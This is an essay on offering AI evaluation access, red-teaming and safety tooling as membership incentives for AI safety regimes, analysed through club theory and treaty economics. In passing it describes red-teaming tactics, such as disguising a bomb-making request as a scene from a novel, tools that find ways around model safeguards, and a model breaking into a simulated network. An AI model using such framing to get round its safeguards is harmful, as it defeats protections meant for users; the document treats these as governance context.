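# Offering evaluation access and safety tooling as incentives to join AI safety regimes

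## What would be offered, and what would be asked in return?

Governments and companies that build or oversee advanced artificial intelligence have begun to make safety commitments. Persuading others to do the same is hard because testing takes time and money, and rivals that skip it may gain an advantage. One way to persuade them is to threaten them with a loss, such as being shut out of a market. Another is to offer help they would value, such as tests for dangerous abilities, expert testers, warnings about misuse, and early access to new models. Researchers have discussed such offers since at least 2023, mostly as a way to draw states into international agreements, but the same reasoning applies to companies.

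A safety regime is a set of shared commitments on AI safety, binding or voluntary, that states or companies can choose to join. One voluntary example is the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries issued in 2023 under the Hiroshima Process. Such regimes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. For instance, an evaluator might ask a model virology questions to learn whether it could help someone grow a pathogen. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail so that the developer can fix the fault. They might disguise a request for bomb-making instructions as a scene from a novel. Incident data are reports of harm, near misses, misuse or unintended behaviour, such as one developer's notice to the others that a criminal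 group has used its model to write ransomware. Safety tooling is the software, test sets, methods and safeguards that people use in this work.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that evaluates advanced AI. One example is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, take those tests as proof that public bodies can audit a company's models and share the findings across a border. They also report that the tests are limited, because rewording a prompt can change a model's score significantly, and that UK AISI said in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system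 as safe. A member who receives test results therefore gets evidence about risk, but still has to decide how to act on it.

### The goods

Six kinds of help come up in the proposals, and different parties hold them.

| Good | Who can supply it | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods and software | Safety institutes, private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, large developers | New institutes, smaller developers |
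| Testers' time | The same bodies, from a small pool of experts | Developers close to a release, regulators without technical staff |
| Access to unreleased models | Only the companies that built them | Safety institutes, outside evaluators, governments that want early warning |
| Incident and threat information | Developers, intelligence and security agencies | Other developers, anyone who defends computer networks |
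| Safety research access (deep model access, computing power, joint projects) | Developers, states that can pay for it | Academics, institutes, researchers in countries without frontier companies |
| Training for officials | States with established institutes, international organisations, companies | Governments that are only starting to regulate AI |

Test software costs almost nothing to copy, and many bodies already give it away. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of how states perform, counts tools and evaluation datasets that domestic institutions publish for others to use, and training programmes that a government funds abroad. By contrast, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes safety talent as very scarce, and the time a red-teamer spends on one company's model is not available to any other company.

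Testers can get different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester can only send prompts and read the answers, as an ordinary user does. Deeper access includes the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, and may let the tester retrain it. Some of the researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review want to leave the deepest tests, those for critical risks, to public auditors with security clearances. Others expect that an institute may be able to run such tests only on models from its own jurisdiction. If they are right, a country without frontier developers could hope to receive another institute's findings but seldom access to the model itself, and the value of the offer would depend on whether institutes accept one another's results.

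Proposals for sharing incident data usually draw on nuclear agreements. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes cross-border reporting systems for high-risk models and cites the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident as a precedent. It also proposes training and resources for developing countries, modeled on assistance from the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization. Complaints about research access go back further. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) surveyed the access that companies gave outside researchers, and treated access before release as a separate topic. Ho and colleagues describe an international AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers computing power and advanced models. They concede that the project might have trouble obtaining the models,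 and that moving safety researchers out of the frontier companies might not be worthwhile.

### Four bargains

The same test suite can figure in quite different deals, depending on who hands it to whom.

In a state-to-state bargain, a government with a well-staffed institute offers another government training, software and test results. In return, it asks the joining state to regulate its own developers, protect sensitive models against theft and report what it learns. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) wants the United States and its democratic allies to lead on AI in a similar way, following the model of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. In practice, the incentive is often computing power. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with security measures and safeguards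 attached.

A state can also bargain with a company. The institute offers expert testers and perhaps information about threats that only a government has. In return, the company gives early access to an unreleased model and information about its safeguards. In stronger versions, it also promises to fix what the testers find or delay the release.

When a company makes the offer to a state, it can supply model access, tools and staff training to the government that joins. It will want something in return, because it worries about where its technology goes. Ho and colleagues point out that developers may be unwilling to export to countries with unsuitable rules, for fear of misuse or theft of proprietary information. A government can reduce that fear by adopting the common safety rules and securing its systems.

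Companies would most naturally offer each other test sets and warnings about misuse. In return, each member would contribute its own incident reports and run the shared tests. Some proposals would go further. In "coordinated pausing", a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that Scholefield and colleagues cover, evaluations for dangerous capabilities determine whether a developer may continue with a model.

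The demands on joiners vary far more than the benefits they receive. Testing before release takes time and requires a developer to give up some secrecy. Reporting exposes its faults to regulators and possibly to rivals. Security measures require money and staff. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a licensing plan that shows how these burdens add up. Before using more than about 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a model, a developer would have to tell its regulator what data, training procedure and hardware it planned to use. Operators of data centres with more than roughly 1,000 high-end chips would have to account for every such chip they bought and turn away unlicensed customers.

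Limits on development are the most demanding thing a regime could ask of its members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the advance towards AI far beyond human ability, with each verifying the other's compliance. A free red-team exercise might well compensate a company for submitting to a test, but it is hard to see it compensating a state for giving up its most advanced AI programme. Economists use the term "participation condition" for the requirement that a member be better off inside an agreement than outside it, after counting what it gives up to join.

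### From access to technology to benefit sharing

In an early account of such inducements, Ho and colleagues described an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. It would achieve little unless states wanted to join. They suggest that some might join out of shared concern about the risks, or in return for money and technical support to implement the standards. A stronger inducement would be to make access to AI technology or computing power conditional on participation. Another body they describe, the Frontier AI Collaborative, could supply the technology by acquiring or developing advanced systems and giving access to states that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI.

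They call this idea speculative and warn that the most valuable systems are general-purpose and can also be used for harm, so a body that shares enough to attract members might spread the danger it was meant to contain. Safety tooling largely avoids this problem because a test for a dangerous ability usually does less damage in the wrong hands than the ability would, although a detailed test on biological weapons may itself contain sensitive knowledge.

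The plan from Trager and colleagues relies mainly on trade. An International AI Organization would certify a jurisdiction's whole system of regulation instead of individual firms. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export specialised chips to them. In the strongest version, a state could be certified only if it wrote these restrictions into its own law. That rule is meant to address a common weakness of international agreements, which is that punishing a violator burdens whoever does it. Under the rule, punishment would happen by default, and states would have to coordinate to prevent it.

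The plan also offers help to states that could not afford a technical regulator. The organisation would monitor firms for them on request, sparing them the expense of building an agency, keeping it up to date and securing its data. It would also lend experts. This help would make joining less expensive, but the reason to join comes from the trade rules.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the inducements. It defines benefit sharing as efforts to widen and speed up other countries' access to the economic and social gains from AI, and it identifies three motives behind the calls for it. Some people want inclusive growth in poorer countries. Some want technological self-determination, so that those countries can shape AI for themselves instead of depending on foreign suppliers. The third motive, and the one that matters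 for safety regimes, is geopolitical. A leading state may share benefits to win adherence to safety standards, calm a race, improve collective security or strengthen its partnerships. The paper divides what a country could share into development resources (computing power, data, expertise, training methods), access to finished AI systems, and financial proceeds.

The argument about standards starts from a collective action problem. All states may gain if everyone follows common rules, yet each has a reason to ignore them. Making access to benefits depend on compliance gives each state a reason to follow the rules. The effect on AI races is less certain. A state that expects a share of the winner's benefits has less to lose by coming second. But in some models of competition, transferring specific technology can bring a laggard close enough to winning to tempt it into a race it would otherwise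 have avoided.

Dennis and colleagues list five difficulties with sharing. It may be redundant, because markets spread the technology anyway. As of January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries. Sharing may also be intractable, given the interests of those who would have to share. It may increase risks or conflict with the strategic aims of leading states, and powerful states may use it to coerce weaker ones.

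This scheme has no separate category for test suites and red-team services. Training and expertise fit under development resources. Threat warnings most closely resemble an example given under collective security, in which the United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China, to prevent collisions in orbit. The giver benefits whenever the recipient is safer, which is a good reason to share the data. But it also makes the data a weaker bargaining chip, because the giver would hurt itself by withholding them from a state that refused to join.

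Others object to the terms of the exchange. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that "sharing" can resemble dependency and on its present course is likely to entrench American and Chinese power. Both later worked on *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), which combines redistribution and capacity-building with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities, so that access comes with safety conditions. A poorer state may also be able to choose between offers. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, classify the international network of safety institutes as a club that screens members by shared values and does not emphasise the development gap. WAICO, which China has proposed, would admit any sovereign state and promise wider access to AI, though in June 2026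 it had little more than a name, a host city and a statement of purpose.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the US government might offer other states, distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Benefit sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged. Money is the standard example, but monitored access to a model one to three generations behind the best can also qualify. Power sharing changes the balance, for example by giving another state a say in how the leader develops or uses its most advanced systems. According to the essay, the line is blurry, because a large enough payment that the giver can never take back starts to resemble power sharing.

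The distinction between ordinary benefits and a share of control affects how much an offer can get in return. Suppose Washington wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. China might fear that the United States would later break the deal and keep sole control of a decisive technology. Ordinary benefits would not address that fear, but a credible share of control might.

Most safety goods, such as test suites and training courses, make a country safer without making it much more powerful. One item in the essay would give other states something closer to power by inviting them to add their own tests to those that American frontier models undergo. If failing such a test could hold up a release, the state that wrote it would have real influence over a foreign company. Without something like this, safety tooling seems a fair exchange for testing and reporting, but only a small part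 of what states would need to be offered for any larger commitment.

### The case for exclusion

Many who want the same commitments doubt that help can secure them, and would instead base membership on market access, export controls or law. Trager and colleagues cite research which found that treaties with enforcement tied to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. The companies and states whose restraint matters most also already employ capable testers, so an offer of testing is worth least to them, while they could gain a great deal by moving faster than a cautious rival.

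Competition can make the problem worse over time. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, expects firms outside an agreement to undercut those inside it. Companies on both sides would then lobby their governments against joining. MIRI would offer incentives, including supervised computing power for beneficial uses and technical assistance for poorer countries. It would also ban imports of AI services from non-members, deny them chips and, if chip-rich states still held out, impose sanctions and visa bans on those states. Chips are easier to withhold than test suites, which anyone can copy. Few companies can make chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced ones.

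The Carnegie Endowment (2025) favoured export controls that sort countries into tiers and use chips as leverage for deals with undecided states, but warned that excessive control would shut American companies out of major foreign markets. By contrast, companies that want to sell in Europe have to comply with the EU's AI Act whether or not anyone has offered them chips or red-teaming. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's commentary on the scientific report of that name, noted that voluntary frameworks raise doubts about whether regulation is adequate, and gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission's powers to enforce the Act would begin.

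It can be hard to tell an offer from a threat, because the difference depends on what the outsider would have had without the regime. A chip licence reserved for members rewards a state that could never buy the chips but punishes one that used to buy them freely. Safety tooling is mostly a reward, since a government that has never had skilled testers loses nothing it had when members get some. But if a state or company faced both an offer and a threat, the fact that it joined does not show which one persuaded it.

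## When does a benefit reserved for members persuade anyone to join?

Economists have studied members-only benefits since the 1960s, mostly in relation to swimming pools, trade unions and climate treaties. Their work, known as club theory, explains fairly precisely when such benefits persuade people to join, and why so many designs also penalize those who stay out.

### Buchanan's clubs

Economists call a good excludable if its supplier can withhold it from people who have not joined or paid, and rival if one person's use leaves less for others.

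| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Private good, such as a loaf of bread | Common resource, such as fish in the open sea |
| Not rival | Club good, such as a swimming pool with room to spare | Public good, such as clean air |

Public goods encourage free-riding. Clean air reaches people who did nothing to clean it, so each person would rather let others pay. Paul Samuelson and many other economists of the 1950s concluded that governments had to intervene. James Buchanan was less pessimistic, and his "An Economic Theory of Clubs" (1965) described groups that share the cost of something and exclude everyone else from using it. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, traces the idea through Buchanan's letters and drafts.

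Each new member of a swimming club helps the others by paying part of the cost but hurts them by taking up room. The club is at its best size when the newest member's two effects on the others cancel out. A bigger pool can hold more people, so the best number of members and the best pool size depend on each other. Buchanan solved for both at once, as Essential Scholars (2023) notes in an introduction to his work.

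Buchanan called his theory of clubs "a theory of optimal exclusion, as well as one of inclusion". Exclusion mattered because people hesitate to pay dues if they expect to get the benefit anyway. He thought that suitable property law could make it possible to exclude people from almost any benefit, even the services of a lighthouse. He also expected small groups to cooperate more readily than large ones, because their members adapt to what the others do.

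Members of a safety regime want every developer to join, because an outsider's carelessly developed model can harm them too. Buchanan's clubs, by contrast, stop admitting members once they become crowded. If a regime offers a benefit that shrinks as more members share it, such as expert testers' time, its members have reason both to admit outsiders and to keep them out. The developer with the riskiest model may be the one whose admission most reduces what existing members receive.

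### Olson's selective incentives

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that a self-interested member of a large group will contribute nothing, even to a goal everyone shares, because no single contribution makes a noticeable difference and people get the common benefit whether or not they contribute. Olson's remedy is a "selective incentive", a reward only for those who contribute or a punishment only for those who do not. The incentive works only if it is worth more to a person than what they have to contribute.

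Olson used this idea to explain large lobbying organisations. People join for the other things the organisation does, and its political power is a by-product. A safety regime that recruited with testing help would work in much the same way. Developers would join for the red-teaming and accept the common rules along with it. But Olson thought most trade unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership.

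Small groups are more likely to provide a shared good. Olson thought a group might or might not provide it if members can notice when one of them stops contributing. If one member gains so much from the good that it would pay for all of it alone, the group will probably get it without any incentives, though the smaller members then tend to leave most of the contributing to the large one. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so they can watch one another. States are a much larger group, and most could stay out of a safety regime without any other state changing its plans.

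### The participation condition

All of this reduces to one inequality. Let n be the number of members, counting the state that is deciding whether to join. V_in(n) is the value each member gets from a club of that size, before costs. C is the cost of joining, including everything a member gives up. V_out(n − 1) is what the same state would get outside, facing a club with one member fewer. The state joins only if

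V_in(n) − C > V_out(n − 1).

In an invented example, ten identical states can join a club, and joining costs each of them 3.5. Each member gains 0.5 for every member, itself included, because members contribute tests and reports that the others can use. "Spillover" is the share of this benefit that outsiders also receive.

| Members, counting the joiner | Joining, after costs | Staying out, no spillover | Staying out, 60% spillover |
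|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.7 |

With no spillover, a state gains from joining only if at least seven others are already members, so the critical mass is eight. Once eight have joined, the remaining two will too. But the first state to join would lose 3.0, so an empty club stays empty, although all ten states would be better off in a full one.

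An agreement can overcome this problem by binding nobody until eight states have signed. Alternatively, a few members can bear the early losses. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests something similar in its plan for an international halt, in which the founding states would do much of the monitoring while it is most expensive so that smaller countries could join later at lower cost.

If 60% of the benefit spills over to non-members, no state joins. With all ten states inside, each nets 1.5, but a state that left would get 2.7 from the efforts of the other nine. A member of any smaller club would also gain by leaving, so reaching a critical mass no longer helps. With these numbers, a full club survives only if less than a third of the benefit spills over.

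A penalty on outsiders can restore full membership, since any penalty above 1.2 makes it unprofitable to leave a full club. But this arrangement is fragile. If the penalty is 1.25 and one state leaves by mistake, the remaining nine each net 1.0, and any of them could get 1.15 by leaving too. To fill the club from nothing, the penalty would have to exceed 3.0, but an empty club has no members to impose it.

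A members' bonus of more than 1.2 would work as well as the penalty if non-members received none of it. However, ten bonuses would cost more than 12 in total, while a penalty that works costs nothing to apply because nobody stays outside. *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (Oliver, 1980) shows analytically that rewards suit small numbers of cooperators and push groups to become smaller and more select. Penalties suit cases where everyone has to take part, but groups tend to use them unevenly, and the hostility they cause can destroy cooperation. The paper makes an exception for rewards that many people can enjoy at once. Club goods fit that exception, which is a good theoretical reason to offer test software instead of money.

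In the model in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, the best policy used only rewards while few players cooperated, then switched to penalties once cooperation reached a set level. According to the paper, climate negotiators probably could not follow this advice, because penalties are so hard to impose between states. Laboratory evidence suggests that penalties can be powerful where someone can impose them. In a game described on Oliver's research page, weak players could either compete to ally with one strong player or unite without it. They united 20% of the time in the basic game and 62% after the experimenters added a penalty system.

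### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) is the best-known attempt to put realistic numbers on such a club, in this case one for cutting carbon emissions. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions, including single countries such as China and groups such as the European Union. Members had to keep their domestic carbon price at or above a target, and they put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He tried four target prices and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%, for 44 regimes in all. Each region weighed its own costs of cutting emissions, the climate damage it would avoid, and its gains or losses from the tariffs. Nordhaus then used a search program to look for stable clubs, in which no region or group of regions could gain by joining or leaving.

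| Target price per ton of CO2 | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | None | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with membership shifting |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with membership shifting |

The United States' payoffs show what drives these results. Suppose the target carbon price is $25 a ton and the other rich countries have joined. Without a tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. At $100 a ton, cutting emissions is so expensive that most regions accept the tariff instead, and even a 10% tariff does not persuade every region to join.

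Nordhaus concluded that without sanctions, the only stable club is one that does almost nothing. He tested this by starting the model with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and giving them no penalty to use. The club collapsed in every run.

In Nordhaus's zero-tariff regimes, members received nothing that outsiders lacked, since a cooler climate reaches everybody. In the terms of the invented example, spillover was complete. The result shows that a pure public good attracts no members by itself. People often read it as proof that rewards fail, but Nordhaus did not test rewards. A club with a members-only benefit might do better. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* describes one that pays refunds to members, which give them a reason to cut emissions and, once they have joined, no reason to leave.

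Nordhaus deliberately left out side payments. Suppose three countries share a surplus of 300 equally and any two of them can rewrite the deal. Two can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80, and then a different pair can overturn that. Giving every member of a safety regime the same test suite avoids the haggling that negotiating a separate package for each joiner would encourage.

The model also assumes that outsiders never retaliate and that trade law changes to permit the tariffs, both of which make the penalties look more effective. Nordhaus warned that the plan could damage the open trading system. The model covers only one period, a limitation of early climate-club models that he later pointed out in *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021).

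### Wide membership and serious commitments

A regime can also attract members by asking less of them. In the ten-state example, if the cost of joining fell from 3.5 to below 2.3 and the benefit stayed the same, all ten would stay despite the 60% spillover. In practice, lighter duties usually bring smaller benefits. Scott Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental treaties would be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow, and VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* finds that climate negotiators have since confirmed this "with depressing regularity".

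In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett found that the number of countries able to sustain full cooperation depends on the problem. For some problems three is too many, and for others 200 is a small number. He also showed that countries will often do better with a modest treaty that everyone joins than with a demanding one that only a few join. Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) traced this trade-off between wide membership and demanding terms to an assumption that all members must adopt identical policies. The trade-off disappears for a broad class of problems once members can take on different duties. A safety regime could therefore require far more of states with frontier developers than of states without them.

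Shallow commitments also make a regime's compliance record hard to interpret. In the 1990s, scholars of the "managerial school" observed that states mostly keep their treaty promises and that punishment does little to explain why. They argued that breaches come from unclear rules or lack of capacity, and that the remedy is consultation, transparency, and technical and financial help. The argument for using safety tooling to recruit states is similar.

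Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member compares orchestras in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She finds equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, so high compliance may only mean that a treaty required little. The measure that matters is a treaty's depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

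In a model of two countries that would each charge 100% tariffs without an agreement, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

The real cases that Downs and colleagues discuss mostly fit their argument. SALT II, a US-Soviet arms agreement, would have let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70%. In trade, where commitments did become more demanding, governments strengthened the penalties when they set up the World Trade Organization. The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War fit less well, because they cut arsenals deeply without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the collapse of the Soviet system may explain those cuts better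 than the treaties do, which is plausible but hard to prove.

The same caution applies to AI. Even if every member of a safety regime passes its evaluations, some might have run similar tests anyway. Technical help can make up for a lack of skill, but it does much less to reduce the temptation to release a model early.

### The same incentives among AI companies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this reasoning to AI companies at an early date. Two companies each decide whether to develop responsibly or to cut corners. Let p be the chance, as one company sees it, that the other will be responsible. Let a be its payoff if both are responsible, b if it alone is, c if it alone cuts corners, and d if both do. It develops responsibly if

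p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

A reward for responsible companies raises a and b, and a penalty for careless ones lowers c and d. Trust raises p, and a company that expects its rival to behave well has more reason to do so itself, as long as the rewards for exploiting the rival's caution are not too large. Shared evaluations therefore have a value that most membership benefits lack, because the results show whether a company's rivals are keeping their word as well as helping the company fix its own model.

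Askell and colleagues list incentives including public praise and criticism, economic gains, legal penalties, and early access to the newest computing hardware. They do not estimate how large any of these would have to be to work. They also recommend joint safety research and shared datasets, within the limits of antitrust law, because solving a safety problem together makes it easier for everyone to be cautious.

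A comparison of two older industry schemes suggests that services for members may need backing from a regulator. The US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice. Observers generally rate it above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. This may be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

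Askell and colleagues call their analysis pessimistic. It assumes that whoever releases a system first gains at least a moderate advantage, which they acknowledge may not exist, and it mostly treats companies as if they cared only about profit. Companies that deal with one another repeatedly also find it easier to cooperate than the single-round game suggests, because a company that cheats can expect its rivals to respond later.

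### Is withholding a benefit a threat?

A critic could say that every such offer is really a threat to withhold the benefit from those who don't join. Arithmetically, this is correct, because the decision to join depends only on the gap between being inside and being outside, and a bonus of 1.2 for members widens that gap as much as a penalty of 1.2 for outsiders. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* makes a similar point about environmental coalitions. Their members cut emissions further when a country joins and less when one leaves, so the same policy rewards joining and punishes leaving.

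Nordhaus's tariff also works in both ways. In the American example, it made joining worth $52.3 billion a year more to the United States, relative to staying out. Only $15.6 billion of that was the loss it would avoid from other members' tariffs. The other $36.7 billion was what it would gain, as a member, by taxing non-members' exports. *Earth stewardship* describes the whole scheme as trade benefits that members give one another.

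Offers and threats differ in ways the arithmetic doesn't capture. One difference, as with chip licences, is the baseline, meaning what the outsider had before. The standard definition of sanctions that Nordhaus cites therefore covers only the withdrawal of customary trade or financial relationships. But baselines change, so a company that has relied on an institute's testers for five years, and has let its own team shrink, would experience losing the testers as a punishment. Membership can also change what a state goes back to if it leaves. Under the MIRI Technical Governance Team's plan, a departing state would have to help neutralise its large chip clusters over twelve months.

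Withholding a benefit can be a threat, even if the company has never received it before, when the company is already entitled to it. Suppose a government institute learns that criminals can strip the safeguards from the model of a company that has not joined the regime. The company has never received a warning before, so silence would take away nothing it had. Most people would still think that a public body owes the warning to the company and its users. A government that withheld it to make the company join would be threatening them.

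It also matters whether outsiders end up worse off than if the club had never formed. Penalties do not always have that effect. Nordhaus found that even non-members preferred a regime with modest tariffs to no regime, because they gained more from the members' emission cuts than they lost in trade. A club that only hands out rewards can still harm outsiders, because a company outside will lose business if customers and insurers begin to treat membership as a sign of safety.

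Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* cites studies of private contracts suggesting that coercive sanctions can crowd out the parties' own willingness to keep a deal, and explores whether the same happens between states. Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) argues that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance, but warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. An offer that leaves outsiders no worse off gives them little reason to retaliate, but it won't persuade a state or company that is content without the benefit.

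## Can these benefits be kept for members, and can members rely on them?

In the example of ten states, a full club held together only if less than a third of its benefit reached outsiders. Whether a safety regime could stay under that limit depends on what it offers, because some safety goods reach outsiders much faster than others. Prospective members also need to know whether the supplier can keep supplying them. Britain learned in September 2026 that its early access to American models depended on the White House as well as on the companies that built them.

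### Which goods can a club withhold?

| Good | Rival? | Excludable? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods and open-source test software | No | No | Copies cost almost nothing, and nobody can recall them |
| Private test sets | Not in use, but each extra holder makes a leak likelier | Yes, until they leak | Developers can train a model on leaked questions, after which its score means little |
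| Testers' time | Yes | Yes | An expert who is attacking one model cannot attack another at the same time |
| Access to unreleased models | Slightly | Yes, by the developer or its government | Tests take up computing power and staff time, and the developer can switch the access off |
| Classified threat information | Not in use, but wide sharing can expose its source | Yes | Governments share it only with people they have cleared |
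| Safety research | Findings no; computing power and deep model access yes | Findings only briefly; computing power and model access yes | Researchers publish, talk and change jobs, but they cannot take a data centre with them |

Private test sets and classified warnings come closest to being club goods, but even they get harder to protect as the club grows. Testers' time is easy to reserve for members, but a large club would have to ration it. The goods that a club could easily give every member are mostly available to outsiders too, and those it can withhold tend to run short. This weakens the case for offering safety tooling rather than money, which Oliver's exception for rewards that many people can enjoy at once seemed to support.

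Non-members also benefit from access to unreleased models when testers publish their findings. From 10 to 13 November 2026, UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. The model broke in on all 12 runs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK’s hardest AI hacking test* (2026). UK AISI announced the results on 1 December, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to act immediately. People in any country could read the findings and strengthen their own networks. Early access gave Britain a few days' notice before the model's launch, and it gave Britain the test results about two and a half weeks before everyone else.

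That head start may be very valuable to a government with power stations and banks to protect. But it is a much smaller benefit than "access to frontier models" suggests, and it shrinks when testers publish quickly.

### The cost of leaving outsiders less safe

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions ask whether safe AI development is a global public good, like a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. A low risk of catastrophe protects every country, including those that did nothing to reduce it, so companies and governments are tempted to free-ride. According to the paper, treating AI safety as a global public good would mean making the knowledge and practices behind it accessible to everyone, which is the opposite of reserving them for members.

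A club can reserve safety tools for its members, but it can't stop outsiders from benefiting when those tools prevent accidents. If a developer in California avoids an accident, Brazil benefits too, even if the developer doesn't let Brazil use its private test suite. Reserving the tools also leaves the club's members less safe than they would be if it shared them, because an outsider without the tools is more likely to cause an accident that harms members too.

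A simple inequality describes the trade-off. Let p be the chance that an outsider joins if the members give their tools to everyone, and q the higher chance that it joins if they reserve them. Let G be what the members gain if it joins, and h the extra harm they can expect if it stays outside without the tools. Reserving the tools makes the members better off only if

(q − p) × G > (1 − q) × h.

Suppose that reserving the tools raises the chance of joining from 10% to 40%, and that a new member is worth 10. The left side is then 3. If h is 4, the right side is 2.4, so the members should reserve the tools. If h is 6, the right side is 3.6, so they should publish them. The case for using a tool as a reward therefore weakens as the tool does more to prevent shared disasters.

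Outsiders may also doubt that members will actually withhold the tools. Once an outsider has refused to join, members can avoid the loss h by giving it the tools anyway, and an outsider that expects this has less reason to join. Members could still refuse, to convince other outsiders that they must join to get the tools. But a government would struggle to defend that policy after an accident that its own unpublished test could have prevented.

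Blomquist and colleagues raise the possibility that a great power may gain so much from AI safety that it funds it whatever others do, like the large member in Olson's small groups. That would be good for safety but would make recruitment harder still. If Washington would fund better tests in any case, and publish them, other governments would not need to join a regime to get them.

Some safety tools are dangerous to share. Blomquist and colleagues point out that certain safety measures also advance what AI can do, so spreading them conflicts with limiting risky capabilities. For example, a program that finds ways around a model's safeguards is useful to both the developer and a criminal. Members have a good safety reason to keep such a program to themselves, so outsiders will believe that they intend to. But they would then want to admit only those they already trust, and would be least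 likely to admit a reckless developer, whose membership would reduce risk the most.

The club could soften the dilemma by publishing its methods and reserving its experts' help for members. The international network of safety institutes already publishes guidance, and an outsider with competent staff can apply it without help. There are too few experts to serve every developer, so the club would have to turn some away anyway. But choosing by membership means sending testers to developers who were cautious enough to join. The club could keep a few testers free for outsiders whose models looked especially dangerous, although this would reduce the reward for joining.

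Zero Energy suggests that building new tests may be a more valuable service than running old ones. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model use. Henry de Zoete, who leads UK AISI, wrote that the institute had expected the test to last much longer. A club that kept producing difficult tests would offer something nobody could get by copying last year's tests.

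The club could also publish everything after a delay. Security researchers often do this with software flaws, giving the maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before revealing it. But AI tests become outdated quickly. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier exercise, an attack on a small and weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had solved the far harder Zero Energy. An outsider that received the earlier exercise eight months late would have had a test that could no longer distinguish between the best models.

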